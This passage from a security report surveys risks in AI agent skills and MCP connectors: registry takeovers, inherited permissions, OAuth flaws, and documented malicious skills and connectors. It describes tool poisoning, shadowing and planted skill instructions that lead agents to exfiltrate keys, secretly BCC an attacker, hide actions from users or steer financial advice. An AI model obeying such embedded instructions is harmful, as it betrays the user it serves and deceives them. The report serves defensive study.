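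- On SkillsDirectory, 44 skills pointed to the other two. GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, one of these repositories 159 times.

The researchers kept the account names so that nobody else could take them, and reported the problem to the registries. Their test shows that takeovers were possible, but they don't describe any by actual attackers. Seven is a minimum because the team checked only repositories with at least five stars, as GitHub accounts can't be registered automatically.

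Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that the other registries distribute files directly, as ClawHub does. A copy stored by the registry remains available if the author renames their account or deletes the repository. But it doesn't protect users from an owner who uploads a bad update, or from someone who steals the owner's token.

MCP connectors have the same problem with links. Li and Gao studied 67,057 MCP servers in six registries, excluding the official one. Four of the six mainly listed links to code hosted elsewhere, and they found that registries did not keep checking who owned those links. An attacker could take over a connector by claiming a deleted or redirected address. One registry, mcp.so, also displayed sample settings that could contain the owner's access token. A reader could use that token to alter the connector without taking over its name.

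Verified names don't fully solve this either. If a company lets example.com expire, anyone who buys it can prove control of the domain just as the company did and publish under com.example.

### Agents that choose their own skills

In May 2025, four months before the MCP Registry launched, Gooding (2025) reported in *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* that one aim of the registry was to let agents find and install connectors dynamically. The Model Context Protocol working group that runs the registry says that ranking or choosing connectors for users is outside its remit.

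Agents can already find and install skills themselves. The *API Reference* for skills.sh describes how programs can search for skills by name or description. An agent that can run commands can also search for and install skills with Vercel's installer, which has an option to skip every confirmation. The installer's "use" command loads a skill for a single session and puts its files in a temporary folder, so the user may not find the skill in the agent's normal skill folder afterwards.

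An agent may not need a registry to find skills. Andrew Qu, who built skills.sh, told Anthropic that someone at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had proposed a standard location for skills on any website. Qu added support for it to the installer. An agent visiting a railway's website could then find the railway's own skill for claiming refunds. If the domain is genuine, the skill would come from the railway, but no registry would have checked it.

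This could help users. The tenant from the earlier example doesn't know which skills exist for handling receipts and is unlikely to read several SKILL.md files before choosing one. An agent can search thousands of entries and read every file in the most promising ones within minutes. ClawHub lets it inspect a skill's files and version history without installing anything.

A person choosing a skill on skills.sh might recognise the publisher, notice a poor audit result or ask a colleague, but an agent mostly has the text its search returns. The wording of a description can sway the agent's choice. The agent may not treat a familiar publisher's name as important unless someone has told it to.

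ClawHub's search favours skills whose names exactly match a word in the query, and popularity has only a small effect. This gives a good new skill a chance against established ones, but it also lets a publisher gain an advantage by putting words in a skill's name that an agent is likely to search for.

The request to install something may not come from the user. If the tenant's agent reads an email that recommends a skill for opening an attachment, it might search for that skill and install it, which would change how the agent works from then on. Models can also invent plausible names for software that doesn't exist. If a stranger has already registered the invented name, an agent that tries to install it will get the stranger's code.

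A person usually installs a skill before starting a task and has time to review it. An agent may install one partway through a task, when it already has access to the user's mailbox and has just read private messages. The skill's instructions then enter a conversation that contains those messages. It is sensible for the agent to read a skill before installing it, but doing so carries some risk because the text can contain instructions aimed at the agent.

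A host program can restore some of the lost scrutiny by letting the agent search freely but requiring the user's approval to install. That approval means little unless the user sees the publisher's name, the source and the exact version, and the program installs the same files that the agent inspected. For a skill from a Git repository, the program needs to record a hash of the files when the agent reads them and check it again at installation, because the publisher could change the files in between.

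## What permissions a skill or connector receives

A skill usually comes with no permissions of its own. The host program copies the skill's folder to the user's computer, and the agent can then follow the skill's instructions using whatever file, command and network access the user has already given it. A connector to an online account also needs a credential for that account, which limits what the connector can do there.

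### Inherited authority

Suppose the tenant has let her agent read her files, run commands and use the internet so that it can organise her photos. She then installs the send-receipts skill. The skill needs only her mailbox to find a receipt, but its instructions can also direct the agent to open files, run commands and contact websites. OpenClaw's skills run code with the agent's own permissions, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rates as a critical threat.

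Security researchers call such access ambient authority, meaning that anything running in the session can use it, even for tasks that don't require it. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill gives the session no new privileges. But the skill can then direct the agent for as long as it stays installed.

The operating system and the host program still set limits. For example, the operating system may stop the agent from opening another person's files, and the host program may ask for approval before running a command. But these limits usually apply to the agent as a whole, so they don't distinguish a command that serves the tenant's request from one that only the skill's author wanted.

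The same skill can therefore be harmless in one session and dangerous in another. If an agent has only a read-only mailbox connector, a bad receipts skill can't delete the user's photos. A skill's reach can also grow after installation. If the user later connects a bank account, the receipts skill can direct the agent's use of that connector too, even though nobody has changed the skill.

### How a skill states its needs

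Rosa, the developer of send-receipts, can describe what her skill needs in the header of its SKILL.md file:

```yaml
---
name: send-receipts
description: Finds a receipt in the user's email and sends it to
  someone. Use when the user asks to send or share a receipt.
compatibility: Requires Python and access to the internet
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python *)
metadata:
  openclaw:
    requires:
      env:
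        - MAIL_API_KEY
---
```

Only two of the six header fields in the Agent Skills standard are meant for stating what a skill needs to run. The `compatibility` field is free text, so a program can't reliably enforce it. The `allowed-tools` field lists tools that are "pre-approved to run", but it is experimental and support may vary between host programs.

The standard has no field for passwords or keys. OpenClaw puts its own field for them inside `metadata`, which the standard leaves open for such additions. The `env` entry lists environment variables, which are named values that a host program passes to the software it starts. In this example, the skill needs a secret key for a mail service. ClawHub uses these entries in its security analysis.

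According to Anthropic's documentation, the `allowed-tools` field in Claude Code lets Claude use the listed tools without asking. Despite its name, the field doesn't limit Claude to those tools, and every other tool stays available under the user's normal settings. With Rosa's header, Claude could run any command that begins with "python" without asking, and a Python program can do almost anything on the computer that the user can. The approval ends when the user sends her next message, although the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. Any rule she has set to block a tool still applies.

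An undated Chinese-language version of Anthropic's documentation describes the same field as a restriction. In its example, a skill called safe-file-reader lists three tools for reading and searching files, and the documentation states that Claude can use only those tools while the skill is active. Under the current English documentation, Claude could still edit files during that time, subject to the usual prompts. A user who relied on the Chinese version would wrongly expect the skill to prevent edits.

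*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how several other host programs treat skills. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line agent, also uses `allowed-tools` to skip permission prompts. Its documentation includes a skill that converts images with a single script but can pre-approve the shell, the program that runs typed commands, so a user who accepts this approves far more than one image conversion. The rules the paper describes for OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex cover whether the agent may load or invoke a skill at all.

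Claude Code does have a field that restricts the agent, `disallowed-tools`, which removes the listed tools until the user's next message. The field isn't part of the standard, and uploading a skill that contains it to claude.ai fails with an error. Claude Code ignores any field it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so if Rosa misspells `disallowed-tools`, her skill will load without the restriction.

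| Field | Effect in Claude Code | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| `allowed-tools` | Skips prompts for the listed tools for one turn | Copilot CLI also skips prompts; support in other programs may vary |
| `disallowed-tools` | Removes the listed tools for one turn | Not in the standard; claude.ai rejects uploads that contain it |
| `compatibility` | None | Free text for people to read |
| `requires.env`, inside `metadata` | None | Tells OpenClaw and ClawHub which secrets the skill expects |

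A skill can gain access to tools before the user has decided to trust it. Many code projects include skills in their folders, and Claude Code applies the `allowed-tools` field of such a skill even when Claude Code is running without supervision in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill "can grant itself broad tool access" and advises users to review these fields first. An organisation can set Claude Code to ignore these fields.

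According to OpenClaw's documentation, the host program adds a skill's secret keys to the environment for the agent's run. Other software that starts during the same run may be able to read them. OpenClaw doesn't pass these keys into a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, so a skill that needs one will fail there. This protects the keys but gives users a reason to run the skill outside the sandbox.

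Declared permissions could protect users better if the host program enforced them. One proposed system, *SkillGuard* (2026), checks each tool call against the skill's declared permissions and asks the user about any call they don't cover.

### What skills declare and what they can do

Pandey and colleagues measured how well skills' declarations match their contents. In July and August 2026 they scanned 6,309 skills from 2,392 publishers. Of the skills, 2,362 came from ClawHub and the rest from another marketplace, skillsmp. The researchers left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that hardly anyone uses.

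A language model read every file in each skill and recorded what the files could enable an agent to do. It found evidence that half of the skills could run shell commands, 35 percent could read files, 31 percent could write files, 31 percent could send data over the network and 13 percent could use credentials. In all, 397 skills could both reach credentials and send data out.

Most of these skills gave users no warning in a form that software could check. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770, or 12.7 percent, listed any tools in `allowed-tools`. The researchers compared those lists with the skills' contents:

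| Result | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| The list matched the contents | 166 | 22% |
| The list only left something out | 300 | 39% |
| The list only included something unnecessary | 147 | 19% |
| The list did both | 157 | 20% |

Adding the last row to each of the two before it gives totals of 59 percent of lists that understated what the skill could do and 39 percent that overstated it. Authors most often left out shell commands and network access, and most often added unnecessary permission to read files. ClawHub's skills were nearly twice as likely as skillsmp's to have a list, but 88 percent of ClawHub's lists understated what the skill could do, compared with 31 percent of skillsmp's.

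Earlier studies found the opposite problem in Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills, whose developers tended to ask for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone blocks an app from using the camera without permission, so a developer who forgets to ask ends up with a broken app, while one who asks for too much may notice no problem. An agent skill, however, can still use the network if its developer leaves network access off its list of permissions.

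The comparison with phones is imperfect because `allowed-tools` was never meant to list every tool a skill uses. An honest author might leave the shell off the list so that the agent asks the user before each command, though the omission may mislead a reviewer. Listing tools the skill doesn't need is more dangerous to the user because it removes the prompts for those tools.

The count of skills without a declaration is the most reliable of these findings, since it requires only reading headers. The rest depend on a model's judgement of what each skill could do. Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built and operates the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it.

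The researchers also ran nearly all of the skills once in a sandbox and recorded shell use for only 518, about one in twelve. A single run triggers few of a skill's possible actions, so the true share could be higher. But in a smaller group of tests with a control run, the testing agent used the shell even without the skill, so the sandbox results don't show how many skills used the shell themselves.

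A skill can have broad access without being malicious. The researchers scored each skill's exposure, meaning how far its capabilities reach and how much an agent's autonomy or memory could extend them. The scanner counted no signs of malice in 1,306 of the 1,621 skills in the top two exposure bands. But a benign skill with broad access can do as much damage as a malicious one if it has a bug or an attacker takes over its publisher's account.

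### Access tokens and OAuth

A skill can inherit access to the tenant's computer without her doing anything further, but her mail is on someone else's servers, and the skill needs a credential to reach it. She would usually provide one through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, traced how MCP servers use OAuth. For the tenant's mailbox, the process could go like this:

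1. The tenant adds a mailbox connector, and her host program contacts it without a token. The connector refuses the request and replies with the location of its authorisation server, which handles sign-in.
2. The host program identifies itself to the authorisation server. It also gives a return address, where her browser should go after she signs in.
3. The host program opens a sign-in page in her browser. The request includes the scopes it wants, such as permission to read mail.
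4. The tenant signs in with the authorisation server. A consent page shows her which program is asking and what it wants to do, and she approves.
5. The authorisation server redirects her browser to the return address with a short-lived code.
6. The host program exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to its later requests.

The code passes through the browser, where other software might intercept it. To make a stolen code useless, the host program creates a random secret $v$ before it opens the sign-in page and sends only its hash:

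$$c = \text{SHA-256}(v)$$

When the host program later exchanges the code, it has to supply $v$ itself. The authorisation server calculates the hash again and issues a token only if the result matches $c$, so someone who has the code but not $v$ can't get a token. This protection, called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), is especially important for agents because they often run on users' computers, where a program can't reliably hide a permanent password.

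Many connectors need a second round of OAuth. If one company runs the connector and another runs the mail service, the first token only lets the host program use the connector. The connector's operator needs a second token from the mail service and stores it on its own servers. That token's scopes determine what the operator can do with the tenant's mail.

Gmail, for example, offers a read-only scope as well as a much broader one that covers reading, sending and permanently deleting messages. Either would let the tenant's agent find the plumber's receipt:

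| | Token that only reads mail | Token that reads, sends and deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the receipt | The tenant does it herself | The agent can do it |
| If the agent misunderstands her | It may show her the wrong message | It may send the wrong message or delete one she needs |
| If someone else gets control of the token | They can read her mail, including password-reset messages | They can also write in her name and delete the evidence |

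A read-only token for a mailbox still exposes sensitive messages, such as bank statements, medical letters and password-reset links for other sites. But it prevents some of the worst mistakes, because the mail service will reject any request the agent makes to delete a message.

Users approve a program's access to an account on a consent page, which doesn't mention skills. Once the tenant has connected her mailbox, any skill in the session can include instructions for the agent to use it. She may have approved sending to forward receipts, but a recipe skill could also contain instructions to send mail. The agent might refuse, or the host program might ask her first, but the token allows the request.

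A token can also permit actions that none of the connector's current tools perform. If a connector that only drafts messages holds a token that can send them, its operator could add a sending tool without the tenant seeing a new consent page.

Many connectors use an API key instead of OAuth. A key is simple to set up, but it often works until someone revokes it and may give the connector access to much more of the account than it needs.

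### The confused deputy

Valid tokens and correct scopes don't prevent a trusted program from using its authority for the wrong person. This is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to protected files, including one that held billing records. A user who couldn't change the billing file told the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler could write there.

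Prompt injection can put an agent in the compiler's position. A stranger without access to the tenant's account can email her hidden instructions. If her agent, which does have access, follows them and forwards her bank statements, the mail service receives a valid token from her usual host program. The token's scopes allow the request, so the service has no basis for refusing it. Pandey and colleagues apply the same term to an agent that a skill has caused to act against its user.

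Connectors can also be confused deputies. Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that MCP servers commonly store a user's authorisation and reuse it for later calls without checking who made them. If a bookkeeper signs in to such a connector on her office's server, a colleague's agent could read the bookkeeper's mail through it.

Narrower scopes limit what a confused agent can do with each account, but they don't prevent harm from combining tools. An agent with a read-only mailbox token can't forward a bank statement by email, but if it also has a social media connector, it could publish the contents there.

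### Authentication on remote MCP servers

All of this assumes that a connector checks tokens. To find out how many do, Zhou and colleagues used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index computers on the public internet. They found 28,715 possible MCP servers, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. All but one of a random sample of 100 were real MCP servers.

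| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who could reach a server in the first group could use its tools. This matters less for a connector that reports the weather, which may have no private data to protect. The researchers examined a random selection of these open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had left open by mistake. It held more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The study gives no estimate of how many similar cases there are.

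The protocol's short history partly explains this. The first version of MCP didn't require remote servers to authenticate callers. The project adopted OAuth for this in March 2025 and revised the rules twice more that year. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many developers built only what they needed to make connections work.

The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one security flaw in every one, 325 in total. They looked for nine types of flaw, including these common ones:

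- On 114 servers, anyone could register a program with any return address. An attacker could register their own address, persuade a user to click a sign-in link and approve it, and receive the code meant for the user's program.
- On 81 servers, a program could skip PKCE or use a weaker version of it.
- On 72 servers, the sign-in process didn't show the user the return address, so she couldn't tell where her approval would go.

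The 119 weren't a random sample of MCP servers with OAuth, so the results don't show that every such server has a flaw. The researchers first kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar program register itself. MCP servers often offer it because their developers can't register every possible host program by hand. Checking servers without it would have required manual work for each one.

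From those 1,118, the researchers removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication, 573 that they couldn't test and 7 that behaved abnormally. Of the 573, 316 were behind strict company access controls. The final sample is about 5 percent of the OAuth servers they found, and it leaves out many that may have had better protection.

The selection also affects which flaws appear, because the researchers chose only servers that offered automatic registration, and the most common flaw is in that feature. But the selection doesn't explain all of the results, because weak PKCE and hidden return addresses can also occur on servers without automatic registration, and 102 of the 119 servers had at least one of those two flaws.

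Ordinary websites don't do much better. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. The flaws don't necessarily lead to stolen accounts, since many of the attacks work only if a user follows a malicious link and approves a request, and the researchers did not take over real users' accounts. They reported the flaws to the operators, and nine of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

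### Who holds the tokens

Even a connector with perfect sign-in has to store its credentials somewhere. GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed credentials, points out that a user who connects to a remote server may share her credentials with both the company that owns the server and the company that hosts it. A hosting company that runs thousands of connectors can end up with access to the accounts of many people who have never heard of it.

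In June 2025, GitGuardian researchers found a serious flaw in the build process at Smithery, an MCP registry that also built and ran the connectors developers submitted. The flaw let a submitted connector read files outside its own folder, including one that held a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company that Smithery used.

The credential should have given access only to a store of packaged software, but it also let its holder run commands on Smithery's machines at Fly.io, which hosted more than 3,000 applications. Most were MCP servers, and some were parts of Smithery's own service. The researchers recorded traffic to one server, and the traffic contained a user's API key. According to GitGuardian, the same method could have exposed the keys of thousands of customers.

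Smithery violated the principle of least privilege by giving its own credential more access than it needed. Its customers couldn't have prevented this by choosing carefully written connectors or reading the code, because the fault was with Smithery, which ran the connectors.

GitGuardian reported the problem on June 13. Smithery replaced the credential on June 14 and finished the repair on June 15. The case shows how much access a single credential could give, but there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

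Most of the connectors relied on long-lasting API keys, which would have made a theft worse. OAuth tokens can grant narrower access and expire sooner, but one theft can still expose many customers if a single company holds their tokens. In a separate attack in 2025, criminals stole OAuth credentials that the sales-software company Salesloft held for its customers and used them against hundreds of companies.

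Storing credentials on the user's own computer also has risks. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP software that stores long-term API keys there as plain text, often in files that every account on the computer can read. The security company found this in several tools, including official connectors for GitLab and Google Maps. A leak from one laptop affects far fewer people than a leak from a host like Smithery. But a host can fix its systems for everyone within days, while users with exposed keys have to find and replace them one by one.

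Removing a connector from the host program may leave a working token on the operator's computers, so a user who stops trusting the connector should also cancel its access in the settings of the account it was using. If the connector used an API key, the user needs to revoke the key at the service that issued it.

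## How malicious skills and connectors cause harm

An attacker can steal email by publishing a mail connector whose code adds a hidden recipient to every message. A skill can do the same with a written instruction to copy the attacker on whatever the agent sends. The attacker can also put an instruction in the description of an unrelated tool, such as a calculator, which may cause the agent to misdirect mail sent through a legitimate connector. Researchers have found the first two attacks in public catalogues and carried out the third as an experiment.

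None of these attacks requires breaking into the mail account, because the user has already connected it. They differ in which part of the add-on carries the harm:

| What carries the harm | What enters | Authority it uses | What the user can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled code | A script or connector with a harmful function | The user's privileges on the computer, or the connector's token | Files, passwords, copies of messages |
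| Instructions to the agent | Text in SKILL.md or a file it refers to | Every tool and account the agent can use | The same, plus money and honest advice |
| Tool descriptions | Text that the host program gives the model | The agent's access to other, honest tools | Private files, misdirected messages |
| Content or code that changes later | An add-on that was harmless when the user chose it | Whatever access the user gave the harmless version | Any of these |

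The categories overlap. Many malicious skills combine a script with an instruction to run it, and harmful code often arrives in an update.

### Bundled code

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as invoices and password resets from their software. Postmark published an MCP server on GitHub so that agents could use the service too. A software engineer in Paris copied the server's code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the JavaScript package catalogue. Postmark said that it had no connection to the package and that its own services were unaffected, according to Paubox, an email company.

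Koi, a security company, exposed the package in September 2025. It found that the first fifteen versions did only what was advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every message to the developer's own address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also traces the change to that version.

If a shop's agent used this connector to send an invoice, the model would supply the customer's address, a subject and the text. The connector's code would then add the second recipient, so that address would never appear in the model's context. Postmark would receive a valid request from the shop's account, and the customer would receive an ordinary email. The second recipient would get a copy of everything the agent sent this way, but not the mail the shop received.

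Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. It called this a guess, based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and that it had 1,643 downloads in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to September 25. If both dates are right, the clean versions and the malicious one all appeared within ten days, so users can't have come to rely on the connector over months, as Koi's account implies they did.

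The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Anyone who had already installed version 1.0.16 still had it, and it would continue to copy their mail.

Skills can carry harmful code in the same way. In an audit of ClawHub, Koi (2026) found two skills for searching Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The search worked, but each time someone used it, the code also gave an attacker control of the user's computer. A third skill, advertised as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw stores its secret keys and sent the contents to an outside address.

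Sometimes neither the code nor the instructions look malicious on their own. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill with three added lines that told the agent to run a backup script on the user's file. The script uploaded the file to the attacker. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) analyses a similar PowerPoint skill and points out that legitimate skills also send data over the network, so a scanner that flagged every upload would produce false positives. To recognise the theft, a reviewer has to compare the instructions with what the script does.

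### Instructions to the agent

Liu and colleagues also found an email skill that achieved much the same as postmark-mcp without any harmful code. Its SKILL.md instructed the agent to add the attacker's address to the BCC field without asking the user's permission or mentioning it in conversation. Because the agent had to add the address itself, the theft would work only if the model followed the instructions.

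The ClawHavoc campaign used written instructions to deliver conventional malware. In February 2026 Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, worked with his own OpenClaw agent to check all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. He classed 341 as malicious, and 335 of those appeared to come from this one campaign. About a third of the 335 offered cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers. Others claimed to summarise YouTube videos, connect to Google Workspace or keep a user's skills up to date. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it.

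The documentation for these skills looked professional. It said that the skills needed another program and explained how to install it. On Windows, this program was a trojan that could record what the user typed. On a Mac, the instructions led to Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

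A person could follow the instructions by hand, or an agent with permission to run commands could do so while setting up the skill. In either case, the malware then ran with the user's privileges, independently of the agent. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, some of the fake updaters also scheduled the malware to run again, so removing the skill did not stop it.

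Koi counted malicious skills, not people who ran the malware. It raised its count to 824 on February 16, after ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and *SkillGate* (2026) cites a later figure of 1,184. The method remained in use after the original campaign. Unit 42 found that on May 17 an account published two skills for users of TradingView, a financial charting site. Both skills had the same kind of fake requirement, but they used a new server to deliver a different password stealer.

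An attacker may also want to do damage without stealing anything. The classification of attacks in *SkillsMetric* (2026) includes skills that delete files or mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, reports real skills with instructions to switch off the user's security measures, which brought the attackers no obvious benefit.

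### Steered advice and pooled money

Two of the skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub between February and May 2026 made money for their publishers without installing malware.

The first, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, offering to compare banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services. It instructed the agent to download a list of about 60 products from a website before answering any question, and always to use the referral link listed with each product. A referral link is a web address that identifies who sent the customer so that the company can pay them a commission.

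A user who asked which broker to choose would therefore get a recommendation from the publisher's list. The publisher could change the list at any time without releasing a new version of the skill, for example to promote whichever company paid the most. Older referral frauds intercept a link that someone was already going to click, but here the agent also made the recommendation, which the user had reason to treat as impartial.

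This skill needed little access to the user's computer because it exploited her trust in the agent's advice. She could end up with a worse account or higher fees and never find out why. But many honest comparison sites also earn commissions, and Unit 42 doesn't show that the listed products were worse than the alternatives.

The second skill, letssendit, needed agents that could spend money. It instructed them to send SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to a wallet that belonged to the skill's operator. Once enough agents had joined, the scheme worked like this:

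1. The operator bought a new token, SENDIT, at its lowest price, before giving any to the agents.
2. The token went on sale to the public, and outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for genuine demand.
3. If those buyers pushed the price up, the operator could sell at a profit and leave them with tokens that were losing value.

The agents' owners risked the money they had contributed. The outside buyers could also lose money, even though they had never installed the skill or used an agent. Unit 42 compares the scheme to a pump-and-dump, in which promoters inflate the price of something they own and then sell it. Unit 42 doesn't report how many agents joined or how much anyone lost, so it is unclear whether the scheme succeeded.

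### Tool poisoning

Users often see only a tool's name or a short summary, while the model reads its full description. An attacker can therefore hide malicious instructions in the description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack tool poisoning.

Invariant's researchers, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, tested the attack on Cursor, a widely used coding agent. They connected it to an MCP server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the agent to read private files first and include their contents as an extra input to the tool. When the researchers asked for a sum, Cursor read a settings file and a secret login key and sent both to the server. Cursor asked for approval before using the tool, but the approval window didn't show the full input, so a user couldn't have seen the key.

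In a second experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted server that could send email. The description of the adding tool now included the claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a different address. When they asked Cursor to send a message, it used the trusted email tool but, without telling them, sent the message to the attacker's address instead of the one they had given.

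Invariant calls this shadowing. Cursor never had to use the malicious tool, because the tool's description was enough to change how the agent used the legitimate one. A user who investigated the missing message could read all the email connector's code and find nothing wrong.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested tool poisoning on a larger scale in *MCPTox*. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned description. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious instruction. The average success rate across 20 model configurations was 36.5 percent, and the highest was 72.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

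The models almost never refused the malicious instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3 percent of cases. In the other failed attacks, the model ignored the malicious instruction or tried to use the poisoned tool itself, which the researchers didn't count as a successful attack. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't mean that a model recognised the danger.

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in that study, so its percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The percentages are also based on the calls that models wrote, some of which a host program might have stopped by asking the user. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns more broadly about such tests that even a fully reproducible evaluation can report an outcome that depends partly on how the researchers labelled the test condition.

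*MCP-ITP* (2026) presents an automated framework for attacks in which the poisoned tool never runs. Another attack, Potemkin, puts false information into a tool's results to mislead the agent about its surroundings.

There is less evidence of tool poisoning outside the laboratory. Microsoft said in June 2026 that it had seen these techniques used against business agents that year, but named no affected organisation. It illustrated the danger with a hypothetical finance team whose agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. An update changes the service's tool description, and the next time an analyst asks about a supplier, the agent also collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary to the service. The analyst has permission to see the invoices and the team has approved the service, so no single step breaks a rule.

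*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, describes the clearest public case, a campaign that used a connector called productivity-suite. The connector offered text formatting and summarising. After a short period of normal use, its server started sending the agent instructions to look for login keys and other secrets and to hide the search from the user.

On August 10, 2026, one GitHub account proposed changes to 23 unrelated software projects. Most of the changes would have added this connector to the project's settings. When Fogel reviewed the case, no project had accepted the change through GitHub, and he reports no victims. The case shows only that someone tried to use tool poisoning against real users.

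### Add-ons that change after installation

Invariant calls it a rug pull when a connector changes its tool descriptions after the user has approved it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP has no way to pin a tool description to a particular version, so a security audit applies only to the day it took place.

Skills can change as well, and the largest install count in any of these cases belongs to a group that did. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, described it in August 2026 in Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. The attacker copied the skills that come with Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar owner name:

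- On July 2, the attacker created a GitHub organisation that imitated Paperclip's and copied the project into it.
- By July 5, the copied skills had appeared on skills.sh. Their files were still identical to the originals.
- On July 11, the attacker added malicious setup instructions to the skills. That day they reached eighth place on the site's list of trending skills.
- By August 2, the skills had more than 1.7 million installs between them. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

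If an agent followed the setup instructions, it downloaded and ran a program that searched more than 100 places where developers keep passwords and keys, including those for cloud services, databases and code repositories. The program sent whatever it found to the attacker, who could then try to enter those systems without further help from the agent.

The 1.7 million figure adds up the install counts of several skills and can count the same person many times, so it doesn't show how many people lost their passwords. Zenity Labs captured individual counts that were each close to 300,000. If most users installed the whole group at once, the group was installed closer to 300,000 times than 1.7 million.

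Some of those installations also happened before July 11, while the skills were clean. Later ones didn't necessarily run the malware, because an agent would open the setup guide only if it had to install or start Paperclip. Automated installs may also have raised the total. One skill showed 2,264 installs on July 5, a lot for a three-day-old copy, though Zenity Labs doesn't accuse the attacker of inflating the count.

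The counters do show that the skills were prominent on a major registry for about three weeks after they became malicious. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many people the attack affected. Zenity, Koi, Snyk and Palo Alto Networks all have a commercial interest in the subject. On August 6, Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries and launched a free service for checking them.

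A skill published in good faith can create the same vulnerability if it takes instructions from a website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for agents. Its skill had agents check the site every few hours and replace their copies of the skill's instructions with any newer version. Moltbook's operator, or anyone who took over the site, could have used this to send harmful instructions to the agents of 1.5 million users, according to the study. The researchers don't report that anyone did.

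That makes the Moltbook skill vulnerable, not malicious. The same is true of many other skills that read forums, social media or other public pages. In the study, 17.7 percent of the ClawHub skills read such pages. An attacker can exploit a vulnerable skill by putting a prompt injection in a forum post that it reads.

### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu and colleagues tried to identify the kinds of attackers who publish malicious skills. They ran suspicious skills from two community sites in isolated test environments that contained fake credentials, then reviewed the results by hand. They confirmed 157 skills as malicious and recorded the techniques each one used.

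Two techniques rarely appeared together. One was downloading and running code from elsewhere, and the other was overriding the agent's existing instructions. Of the 157 skills, 110 used only the first, 16 used only the second, 8 used both and 23 used neither. The odds ratio measures how strongly two techniques go together, and a value of 1 would mean no association:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{8 \times 23}{110 \times 16} \approx 0.1$$

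The researchers concluded that there were two main types of attacker. They classed the publishers of the 110 skills as data thieves, because these skills usually collected passwords and keys and often sent them to a server the attacker controlled. They classed the publishers of the 16 skills as agent hijackers, who wanted control over what the agent did. One hijacking skill was presented as a safety tool that would make the agent truthful, and contained a claim that nobody could bypass its rules. Another, for the messaging service Slack, contained an instruction that the agent must not use its tool for asking the user questions.

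One publisher released 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1 percent. Each imitated a different brand, in fields including finance, healthcare and office software. The 85 skills downloaded and ran outside code, but they shared 26 identical lines of text assuring users that the skill never transmitted their credentials.

This publisher's skills may make data theft look more typical of attackers than it is. At least 83 of its 85 skills downloaded outside code, and at most 8 of those can also have overridden instructions, so the publisher accounts for at least 75 of the 110 data-theft skills. At most 35 of the other 72 malicious skills, less than half, are data-theft skills. The sample is also from January 2026 and doesn't include ClawHub.

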